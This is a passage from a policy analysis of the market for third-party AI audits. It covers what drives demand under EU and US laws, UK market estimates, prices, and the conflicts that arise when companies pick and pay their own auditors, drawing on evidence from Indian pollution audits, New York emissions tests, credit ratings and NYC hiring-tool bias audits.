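| New or modified model | EU code of practice; extra audits under California's SB 1119 | Follows releases, so hard to predict | By delaying a release or treating a change as minor |
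| Certificate expiry | AI Act certificates, after four or five years at most | A peak every few years | By letting the certificate lapse and withdrawing the system |
| Surveillance visit | Yearly check between certifications | Regular but smaller | Very little while it keeps the certificate |

### A spike or a steady income

Suppose a law requires outside approval of 300 systems already in use, each approval takes ten working days, and companies introduce 30 more systems every year. If approvals never expire, assessors sell 3,000 days of work in the first year and 300 in every later year. If each assessor can charge for 200 days a year, the work needs 15 assessors in the first year and the equivalent of one and a half after that.

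If the law instead requires a new test every year, and no company retires a system, demand is 3,000 days in the first year, 3,300 in the second and 3,600 in the third. The market needs 15 assessors in the first year and 18 by the third. A firm that can foresee this has good reason to hire and train permanent staff. It can also spend $500,000 on a set of tests and recover the cost over five years of sales. A firm facing the spike would be wiser to use temporary contractors and existing tests.

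Recurring duties can produce uneven demand if everyone starts on the same date. SB 1119 requires the first chatbot audits by 1 January 2029 and further audits every two years, so many operators will probably buy audits in 2028 and 2030 and few in 2029. Smaller operators join in 2032. Lawmakers could have spread demand more evenly by staggering the first deadlines, for example by company size.

Steady demand for testing doesn't guarantee any one tester a steady income. Illinois requires developers to retain an auditor every year, but it sets no minimum term and doesn't require them to keep the same one. If two firms split the eight audits in the example equally, each would lose a quarter of its Illinois income when one customer left. That risk may make an auditor reluctant to report bad findings.

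### Demand from customers, insurers and courts

Laws also lead to tests they don't require. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The interviewees expected both regulation and market forces to make assurance grow as a profession. The two are often connected, because a company with a legal duty can pass some of it on to its suppliers.

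The retailer in New York can refuse to buy hiring software unless the vendor supplies a current bias audit. If enough retailers do this, a vendor with no audit duty of its own will commission an audit every year to keep its customers. Whether a buyer can insist on an audit depends on its bargaining power. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, observe that car manufacturers can demand extensive certification from their suppliers, while a European start-up that builds on a large technology company's model usually has to accept that company's terms. This is a persuasive reason to put a testing duty on the model company itself, although Soder and Oueslati were campaigning for such a duty.

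Laws can affect buyers abroad. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites a study by British regulators that suggests more UK customers are looking to the EU AI Act and New York's hiring law when they shop for assurance. But most customers buy assurance to protect their reputations, according to DSIT's economic analysis. These customers may want a recognisable certificate more than a thorough test.

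Governments can create demand for testing as buyers. Groves and colleagues regard procurement as a useful way to get organisations that use AI to rely on assurance. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported an early government plan to build a free self-assessment tool into UK procurement policy. A bidder can complete a self-assessment without paying anybody, so the tool may improve companies' habits without creating much work for testers. A department that asked each bidder for an independent report would create much more work, particularly if it refused reports more than a year old.

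Insurance could have a similar effect. An insurer that covers harm caused by AI wants to know how likely that harm is, and because policies usually last a year, it can ask for new evidence at each renewal. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard it developed. It is too early to know how many insurers will insist on outside tests, or how demanding those tests will be.

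The last source of indirect demand is the hope that a test will help in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave companies civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a state-designated private body had certified the system. A later version replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

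The legislature dropped both. As enacted, SB 813 makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A chatbot company can tell the jury about such an audit, but the jury can still find the company careless. The injured person can also use the audit if the auditor warned of the fault.

The change greatly reduces what an audit is worth as legal protection. For example, a company that faces a $50 million lawsuit once every 25 years on average, and loses half the time, has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Immunity would save all of it, so a $300,000 audit would be well worth buying. If the audit is only evidence, and lowers the chance of losing from 50% to 45%, it saves $100,000 a year, and the company would need other reasons to buy it. Full immunity would have produced more audit sales, but it would also have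 rewarded companies for finding the certifier most likely to approve them.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, fears that the clause could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". It objects that SB 813 gives weight in court to standards that the act doesn't define. The fear is reasonable up to a point, because a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why a company skipped an audit that its competitors bought. But the clause mentions only audits that took place, and the act doesn't make a company liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards. The clause can also have little influence until the state has identified some standards. The act takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, and the state's deadline for publishing the criteria for auditors is a year later.

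CIO Dive reports that many enterprises also have outside vendors audit their AI voluntarily. Miranda Bogen of CDT told the publication that California's new laws were a first step towards a system with more "required or expected" audits. A company that expects an audit requirement in two years may buy a trial audit now to find its problems before a regulator can see them.

### How big the market is

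The UK has the most detailed official figures. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services there, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA). GVA is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so sales would be higher. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, mistakenly describes the £1 billion as revenue.

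Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that assure the AI they use themselves. The products include advice, training and software as well as tests. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. External testing is therefore worth considerably less than the headline figure, and legally required testing is worth even less.

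DSIT forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at a similar rate. Ten months later, the roadmap's forecast for the same year was £18.8 billion, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The first figure implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024, and the second about 30%. The forecast nearly tripled in ten months and came from a government that wants the industry to grow, so it is a poor basis for a business plan. In June 2026, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, still gave the market's 2024 size alongside the higher forecast.

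Soder and Oueslati cite an estimate of $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, more than 200 times the UK's 2024 figure. That estimate covers a "broader AI assurance market", which presumably includes much besides outside tests, so it is a poor guide to the income from an audit law. The formula gives a better estimate, even with rough numbers. Eight Illinois audits a year at $5 million each, far above the price assumed earlier, would bring in $40 million.

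### Prices, money and people

Reliable prices are scarce. AI Audits USA, which sells New York bias audits, says that most of its competitors put every customer through a sales call and publish no prices. It advertises flat fees, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also says that the price of an audit rises with more tools, messy data, the need to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity, and repeat tests after the customer fixes a problem. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, but no one had yet carried out an assessment under the Act.

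A thin market can also make each audit expensive, because some costs stay the same however few audits are done. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that an earlier version of California's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and registered firms did only ten audits a year, the register alone would add $500,000 to the cost of each. A hundred audits a year would cut that to $50,000. The enacted register may cost less, but so far California has given it only one mandate for audits of AI products.

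Testing organisations can draw on investment, donations or grants while they wait for legal duties to create demand. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, announced $80 million from investors in September 2025. METR relies on donations, so its evaluations don't depend on a legal duty or a paying customer. The UK has set aside £11 million for new methods of assuring highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026. Investors will presumably want a return eventually, and grants run out, so a predictable yearly duty is attractive to both kinds of organisation.

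Accounting firms already sell yearly audits to many of the companies that will need AI audits, and they can use revenue from that work to hire new staff. PwC launched an AI assurance service in the UK in June 2025. A large firm could also spread its costs across audits required by several laws. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's design code for children's online services also require third-party audits. However, an accounting firm that helped a developer build its risk controls may not be independent enough to audit them.

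People with the skills for assurance work are rare, and everyone in the market needs them. Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed on how much of each. UK providers told the government that they struggle to find staff with the full range of skills. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, adds in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that the field has no agreed list of competencies, no clear career path and no professional body. The government has set up a consortium to start on a list of competencies and write a voluntary code of ethics.

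The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of AB 1405 argued that AI auditing lacked qualified people and accepted methods, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. Soder and Oueslati argue that lawmakers need not wait until there are enough auditors, because a mandate gives new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market, and their arrival lowers costs. They would excuse a company only if it couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks, much as the final European code does.

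Whether there would be enough auditors depends on the size of the mandate. Eight audits that each occupied six people for three months would take 12 person-years of work. The 18 months between the signing of the Illinois act and the start of its audit duty seem long enough to find a dozen people, though they may not all be very good. But an immediate requirement to audit every high-risk system in Europe each year would probably lead to long queues, or to many hasty audits by people who were still learning the job.

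### What weakens demand

Delaying a legal deadline hurts the firms that prepared for it earliest. The Digital Omnibus moved the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems back by 16 months. A certification firm that had hired ten assessors at €90,000 a year to be ready for August 2026 would have to spend another €1.2 million on salaries before the new date, or find them other work. After that, a sensible firm may wait until the last moment to hire for the next deadline, and the resulting shortage of assessors becomes a reason to postpone again.

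Vague or narrow definitions reduce the number of duty-holders, and sometimes let organizations decide for themselves whether they are duty-holders. New York's law covers only certain automated tools, and employers have considerable latitude to decide whether theirs qualify. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for the audits that the law had produced between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often has automated features, but not all of it falls under the law.

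The published audits are too few to support many auditors. AI Audits USA cites a 2025 academic finding that two firms, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting, each produced roughly 20% of the published reports. If that share applies to the 44 reports, each firm published about nine in 16 months. Unpublished audits would add to the total, but a firm would still need other business to keep a full-time research team.

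When enforcement is weak, duty-holders may stop buying tests even though the law still covers them. An employer that used an unaudited tool in New York for 100 days could face almost $150,000 in penalties. If it thinks the city has a 1% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is just under $1,500, and skipping the audit may look cheaper. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) predicts more frequent investigations after a critical review of the city's enforcement. At a 20% chance of detection, the same employer would expect to lose almost $30,000. Hiring a few more inspectors can therefore increase demand for audits, just as passing a new law can.

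Recognising one audit under several laws also reduces demand, but for a better reason, since it avoids duplicate audits. If three states each required the eight developers to buy an audit every year, the developers would need 24 in total. If the states accepted one another's audits, eight would be enough, and a developer could spend part of the savings on a more thorough audit, though it would not have to. The Illinois provision on equivalent federal rules could have a similar effect, and SB 813 requires California's agency to allow, where practicable, the reuse of audits that companies or auditors prepared for substantially similar requirements.

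Future laws could raise or lower total demand for external testing. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing and verification. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the new laws in Illinois and California, although both would prefer a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have required audits of frontier developers nationwide and blocked new state duties on the same subjects. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. An auditor deciding in December 2026 whether to hire for 2028 can count on demand from the Illinois audits, but most other demand is uncertain.

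## The incentives of a company that chooses and pays its tester

Under the Illinois act, a company that must buy an audit every year can choose any auditor that meets the act's conditions and negotiate the budget. A thorough auditor is more likely to find a fault, and a reported fault costs money, so the company has a financial reason to prefer an auditor who looks less hard. Even an honest manager may choose the less thorough firm because it is cheaper and its shorter list of questions makes it easier to work with.

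### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and real ones could be quite different. A developer can hire one of two audit firms. The thorough firm charges $400,000 and has a 40% chance of reporting a fault. The less thorough firm charges $100,000 and has a 5% chance of reporting one. A reported fault costs the developer $2 million in repairs, delay and lost business.

| | Thorough audit | Light audit |
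|---|---|---|
| Fee | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a reported fault | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost of a reported fault | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Total expected cost | $1.2 million | $200,000 |

The light audit saves the developer $1 million unless something offsets the difference. Only $300,000 of that comes from the lower fee. The other $700,000 comes from faults that the light audit doesn't report, so subsidising thorough audits would not be enough. Even if a grant paid the thorough firm's whole fee, the developer would still save $600,000 by hiring the light one.

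A regulator could instead penalise companies for poor audits. If it detects one poor audit in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the $1 million saving. At the Illinois maximum of $3 million, the state would need to detect more than one in three. Poor audits are also hard to detect, because their signed reports may look much like those from good audits.

### When the company pays for its own faults

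An unreported fault may lead to an outage, a lawsuit or an emergency repair, and the example so far leaves out those costs. Suppose each fault that the audit misses eventually costs the developer $3 million on average. The thorough audit reports 35 more faults per 100 audits than the light one, so it saves the developer an expected 0.35 × $3 million, or $1.05 million, per audit. That is more than the $1 million gap, so the developer now does better with the thorough audit by $50,000.

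The general condition needs a few symbols. Let C be the fee and p the chance of a reported fault, with the subscripts T and L for the thorough and light audits. R is what a reported fault costs the company, and U is what an unreported one costs it. If the regulator detects a poor audit with probability d and then imposes a penalty of F, the company does better with the thorough audit when:

(p_T − p_L) × (U − R) + d × F > C_T − C_L

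In the example without a penalty, the left side is 0.35 × $1 million, or $350,000, and the right side is $300,000. The thorough audit is no longer the better choice once U falls below about $2.86 million.

The difference between U and R matters most. If a reported fault costs the company more than an unreported one, the company won't choose a thorough audit over a light one out of self-interest, even at the same price. U is an average over all unreported faults, including those nobody ever notices. If only one in five comes to light, each of those must cost the company $15 million for U to reach $3 million.

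U also leaves out harm to other people that the company doesn't pay for. Suppose an unreported fault does $20 million of damage and the company pays for a tenth of it. U is then $2 million, the same as R, so the company chooses the light audit to save $300,000 in fees. If the company would have repaired the faults that a thorough audit reported, its choice causes an expected $7 million of damage.

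A company that fears its own faults may still avoid a thorough official audit, because it can learn about the faults in private. Suppose a reported fault costs $2 million, of which $500,000 is for repairs and the rest comes from publicity and delay. The company hires the thorough firm for a confidential test, repairs what it finds, and then buys the light audit for publication. If the private test finds everything the light audit would have found, the company can expect to spend $400,000 on the test, $200,000 on repairs and $100,000 on the audit, or $700,000 in total. The expected cost is $1.2 million with the thorough official audit, and $1.25 million with the light audit alone once the extra unreported faults are included.

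The public gets a safer model this way, but a regulator or buyer can't distinguish the published report from one by a company that skipped the private test.

### The tester's side of the bargain

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that outside evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies may assess those companies favourably to keep their business. If the law requires an audit every year, each company can withhold the next contract from its audit firm every year.

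Model evaluators depend on their customers for access as well as money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily and can refuse an evaluator access to future models. An evaluator might therefore soften a finding or leave it out. This pressure can affect even a non-profit that charges nothing, because it can't do its research without models to test.

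An audit firm can earn more from selling a customer other services than from the audit itself. A firm that sells a $100,000 audit and hopes to sell the same customer $1 million of consultancy risks losing the consultancy work if its report is unwelcome. Independence rules don't always stop a firm from selling unrelated work to a customer it audits.

Competition adds to the pressure on testing firms to be lenient. A strict firm may lose any customers who want leniency to a more lenient competitor, which can also charge less because it does less work.

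The Illinois ban on contingent fees prevents crude corruption, such as a $50,000 bonus for a clean report, but still lets the developer choose its auditor. Suppose two firms charge the same flat fee, and one reports faults in 40% of its audits while the other reports them in 5%. A developer that knows their records can hire the lenient firm without breaking the ban. So even with a flat fee, this year's result affects an auditor's chance of winning next year's contract.

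### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether these incentives distort reports comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to buy an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

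The system's formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The most likely explanation is that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

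Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, joined a new system, and the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made several changes at once:

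- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

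Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at a sample of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The gap was wider for particles in chimney gases, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit and the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also favoured numbers just below the limit. Of their particle readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

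Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the difference can't be due only to better firms joining the new system.

The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the law, which left plants just over the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the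 limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated improvement, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

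The experiment also can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that flat pay would have worked on its own, because plants that could still choose their auditors would have kept looking for lenient ones. A ban on contingent fees has the same weakness, because it still lets a company choose a lenient tester.

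### Fixed fees and lenient emissions tests

In New York State's vehicle emissions testing, the fee is fixed but the customer still chooses the tester. Drivers must have their cars tested at a licensed private station, and the state sets the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, whether the car passes or fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

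Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect of each competitor was small, but some stations had many competitors.

The stations were protecting their repair business. A driver whose car failed the test was 11% less likely to return the following year. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and stations typically kept about half of such revenue after direct costs, which made the test fee trivial by comparison.

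Nobody retested these cars, so the evidence of leniency is indirect, but the pattern of results is fairly convincing. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't respond to nearby competitors. The effect of competition was clear for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones. New stations, which most needed to win customers, responded more strongly than established ones.

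In 2010, New York officials made nearly 7,000 inspections of the state's stations, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences. Stations were evidently still lenient despite a fair amount of enforcement. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a related pattern in a state that tightened its emissions limits, where more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

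### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit ratings are judgements about the future, which makes them more like AI audits than exhaust tests are. An agency estimates how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Investors used to pay, but agencies switched to charging companies in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share.

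For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business, and many policymakers expected more competition to improve it. Then the share of corporate bond ratings issued by Fitch, a smaller agency, grew from less than a tenth in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the effect of this competition in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others.

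Where Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated the safer "investment" grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Shopping for a lenient agency can't easily explain this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency rates carefully partly to protect its future profits, and those profits are smaller when a competitor takes a share.

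This was not an experiment, and Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. But companies' accounts predicted default just as well in those industries, which counts against that explanation. Competition doesn't always do harm, and Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. More AI auditors would shorten queues and probably lower prices, but they might not make audits more rigorous.

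### When customers might pay for rigour

The most hopeful argument for letting customers choose their tester is that lenient testers get a bad name, which deters those with enough future profit to lose. Suppose an auditor finds a fault and thinks reporting it carries a 30% chance of losing a customer worth $500,000 in future profit, an expected cost of $150,000. Hiding the fault carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would destroy the auditor's firm. An established firm with $10 million of future profits has an expected loss of $500,000 from hiding the fault, so it does better to report it. A new firm with $1 million of future profits has an expected loss of only $50,000, so it gains by hiding the fault. If competition cut the established firm's future profits to $2 million, its expected loss would fall to $100,000, and it too would gain by hiding the fault.

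Reputation therefore works best when testers have a lot to lose and their mistakes come to light quickly. Becker and Milbourn note that investors may wait ten or twenty years to learn whether a bond rating was right. In 1995, a former executive of Moody's called the agency's track record "our bread and butter". The executive probably meant it, but a track record is hard to judge when the events that ratings should predict are rare.

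Even in Gujarat, a few accurate auditors stayed in business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had chosen. Fifteen of them reported, on average, less pollution than the engineers found, while the other two showed no clear bias. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more from both audits and consulting, and their customers received fewer costly penalties. With only 17 auditors, the estimates are imprecise, and the evidence on pay is especially weak.

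Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The worked example, without the company's own loss from unreported faults, shows how this could happen. Suppose a clean report from a thorough auditor would bring a developer $1 million of extra profit from business customers, and a light audit would bring none. The original developer expects a clean report from the thorough firm 60% of the time, so its expected extra profit is $600,000, less than the $1 million it saves with the light audit. A developer that is confident in its model might expect a fault report only 5% of the time from the thorough firm and 1% from the light one. The light audit saves it just $380,000, while its expected extra profit from the thorough audit is $950,000, so it hires the thorough firm.

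This works only if buyers can tell the two kinds of audit apart. If they reward any clean report, both developers choose the light audit, because it is more likely to come back clean. Buyers who insist on an audit can then make quality worse. The head of Gujarat's regulator said that the agency knew the good auditors from the bad. A company buying software may not know this unless the report describes what the auditor tested and what access it had.

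Buyers who rely on a report don't always want bad news, either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", partly because investors dislike downgrades. An investor who already owns a bond loses money when its rating falls. A bank that has spent two years building its customer service around one AI model may not want an audit to conclude that it should stop using the model. Buyers have more reason to want a rigorous report before they commit.

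Liability instead raises U, the company's own loss from an unreported fault. It gives a company a good reason to look for faults when victims can identify the cause, prove it in court and collect damages. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can probably do all three, but a job applicant rejected by a biased tool may never learn that the tool was biased. Liability also has little influence on a start-up that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster, and it may encourage confidential tests more than published ones. The tester's own liability to outsiders is usually too limited to make up for these weaknesses.

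Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural candidates to pay for audits. (Two of the paper's many authors work for a company that insures AI.) An insurer will pay for rigorous testing if it covers the harm, sets its price according to the findings, and trusts the tester. It has no reason to do so if the policy excludes AI, as some insurers want, or caps the payout far below the possible damage. An insurer that owes at most $10 million has little reason to distinguish a $50 million accident from a $5 billion one. If the developer still chooses the tester, insurers competing for the developer's business may also accept a weak report.

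### How closely AI testing resembles these markets

AI audits share the central feature of all three markets: the customer, or the company under examination, usually chooses or pays the tester. AI auditors, like the testers in those markets, are also tempted to sell other services. The comparison is strongest for routine audits that many firms can perform, such as checks of hiring tools. A small employer looking for an inexpensive bias audit is in much the same position as a driver looking for an emissions test.

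The market for evaluating the most capable models is different because it is very small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked on it full-time, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A well-known evaluator therefore has a reputation to protect and few competitors that could replace it. Duflo and colleagues also expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, though they add that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without regulation. There are also few customers, so losing one hurts an audit firm much more than losing one driver hurts an emissions station.

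A tester's errors come to light sooner for some risks than for others. Thousands of users try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a tester that wrongly calls those safeguards strong may be embarrassed within days. A tester that wrongly says a model can't help build a biological weapon may never be found out, because such attacks are rare and investigators may not learn what role a model played. Concern for reputation should therefore do more to keep testers accurate about everyday safeguards than about catastrophic risks, where a mistake would do the most harm.

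Leniency is also harder to prove in AI testing. The engineers in Gujarat could show that a reading was false by measuring the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results because they used different prompts, gave the model different tools or spent different amounts of time, and the developer may have updated the model before anyone repeats the test. An AI auditor can therefore please a customer without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test or accepting a narrower scope, and can defend either choice as professional judgement. The older studies mostly measured false or inflated results, so they provide little evidence about how common this kind of leniency would be.

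## Results of mandatory audits in New York hiring and on EU platforms

Two laws have required outside audits of algorithmic systems for long enough to show some results. New York City has enforced its hiring law, Local Law 144, since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. Few New York employers have published an audit, and the required calculation can miss large differences in treatment. The city hardly checked the results for the first two years. DSA audits cover much more and have produced many unfavourable opinions, but the European Commission opened its first major cases before it had received any of these audits.

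### The employer's duty and the auditor's independence

Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and it penalises only employers and employment agencies. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how heavily the employer relies on it. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a retailer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and the CV 25% needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35% for the score and 40% for the interview, it no longer needs one, although the score still decides many close cases. The retailer sets these weights itself and doesn't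 have to publish them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it needed an audit.

The rule requires auditors to be capable of objective and impartial judgement, but it doesn't require any qualifications or experience. It bans employment and financial ties to the employer or vendor only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets only a minimum for what a bias audit must cover. It defines the audit as an impartial evaluation that includes, but is not limited to, testing for different effects by sex, race and ethnicity. An auditor could also look at age or disability, but nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required categories.

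### How the impact ratio works

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 15% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75.

American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Because New York City's law has no pass mark, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could cite that figure in a discrimination claim, so an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it.

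The auditor calculates ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, 23 groups in all. Some of these groups are very small. In one of DCWP's invented examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that this excludes some of the groups most vulnerable to algorithmic bias. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits. The objection is fair, though the published summary must still include the excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio. Combining several years of data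 might be a better remedy for small numbers.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then compares the shares as a ratio. But an employer may set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio at the employer's cutoff is 0.33, but the audit doesn't have to include it.

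When several employers share an audit, the pooled data can hide a problem too, as in this example:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 180 of 900 | 180 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 190 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

Employer A selects women half as often as men, yet it can publish the combined ratio of 0.95 if it gave the auditor its own data. The combined ratio hides the difference because Employer B's numbers are larger.

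Pooling employers' data can also suggest bias where there is none. Suppose Employer C selects half of its 100 female and 900 male applicants, and Employer D selects a tenth of its 900 female and 100 male applicants. Each selects women and men at the same rate, but together they select 14% of women and 46% of men, a ratio of 0.30, because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't require employers that pool data to have hired for similar jobs, so they may publish a ratio that doesn't describe any of them.

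If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be artificial. DCWP has set no threshold for significance and no standard for test data. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to applicants from 13.

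The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The students found audits in such varied places on employers' websites that an applicant might easily miss them.

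According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were above 0.8. These mostly favorable results are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers whose tools performed badly had more reason to stop using them, to treat them as outside the law, or to keep the results private.

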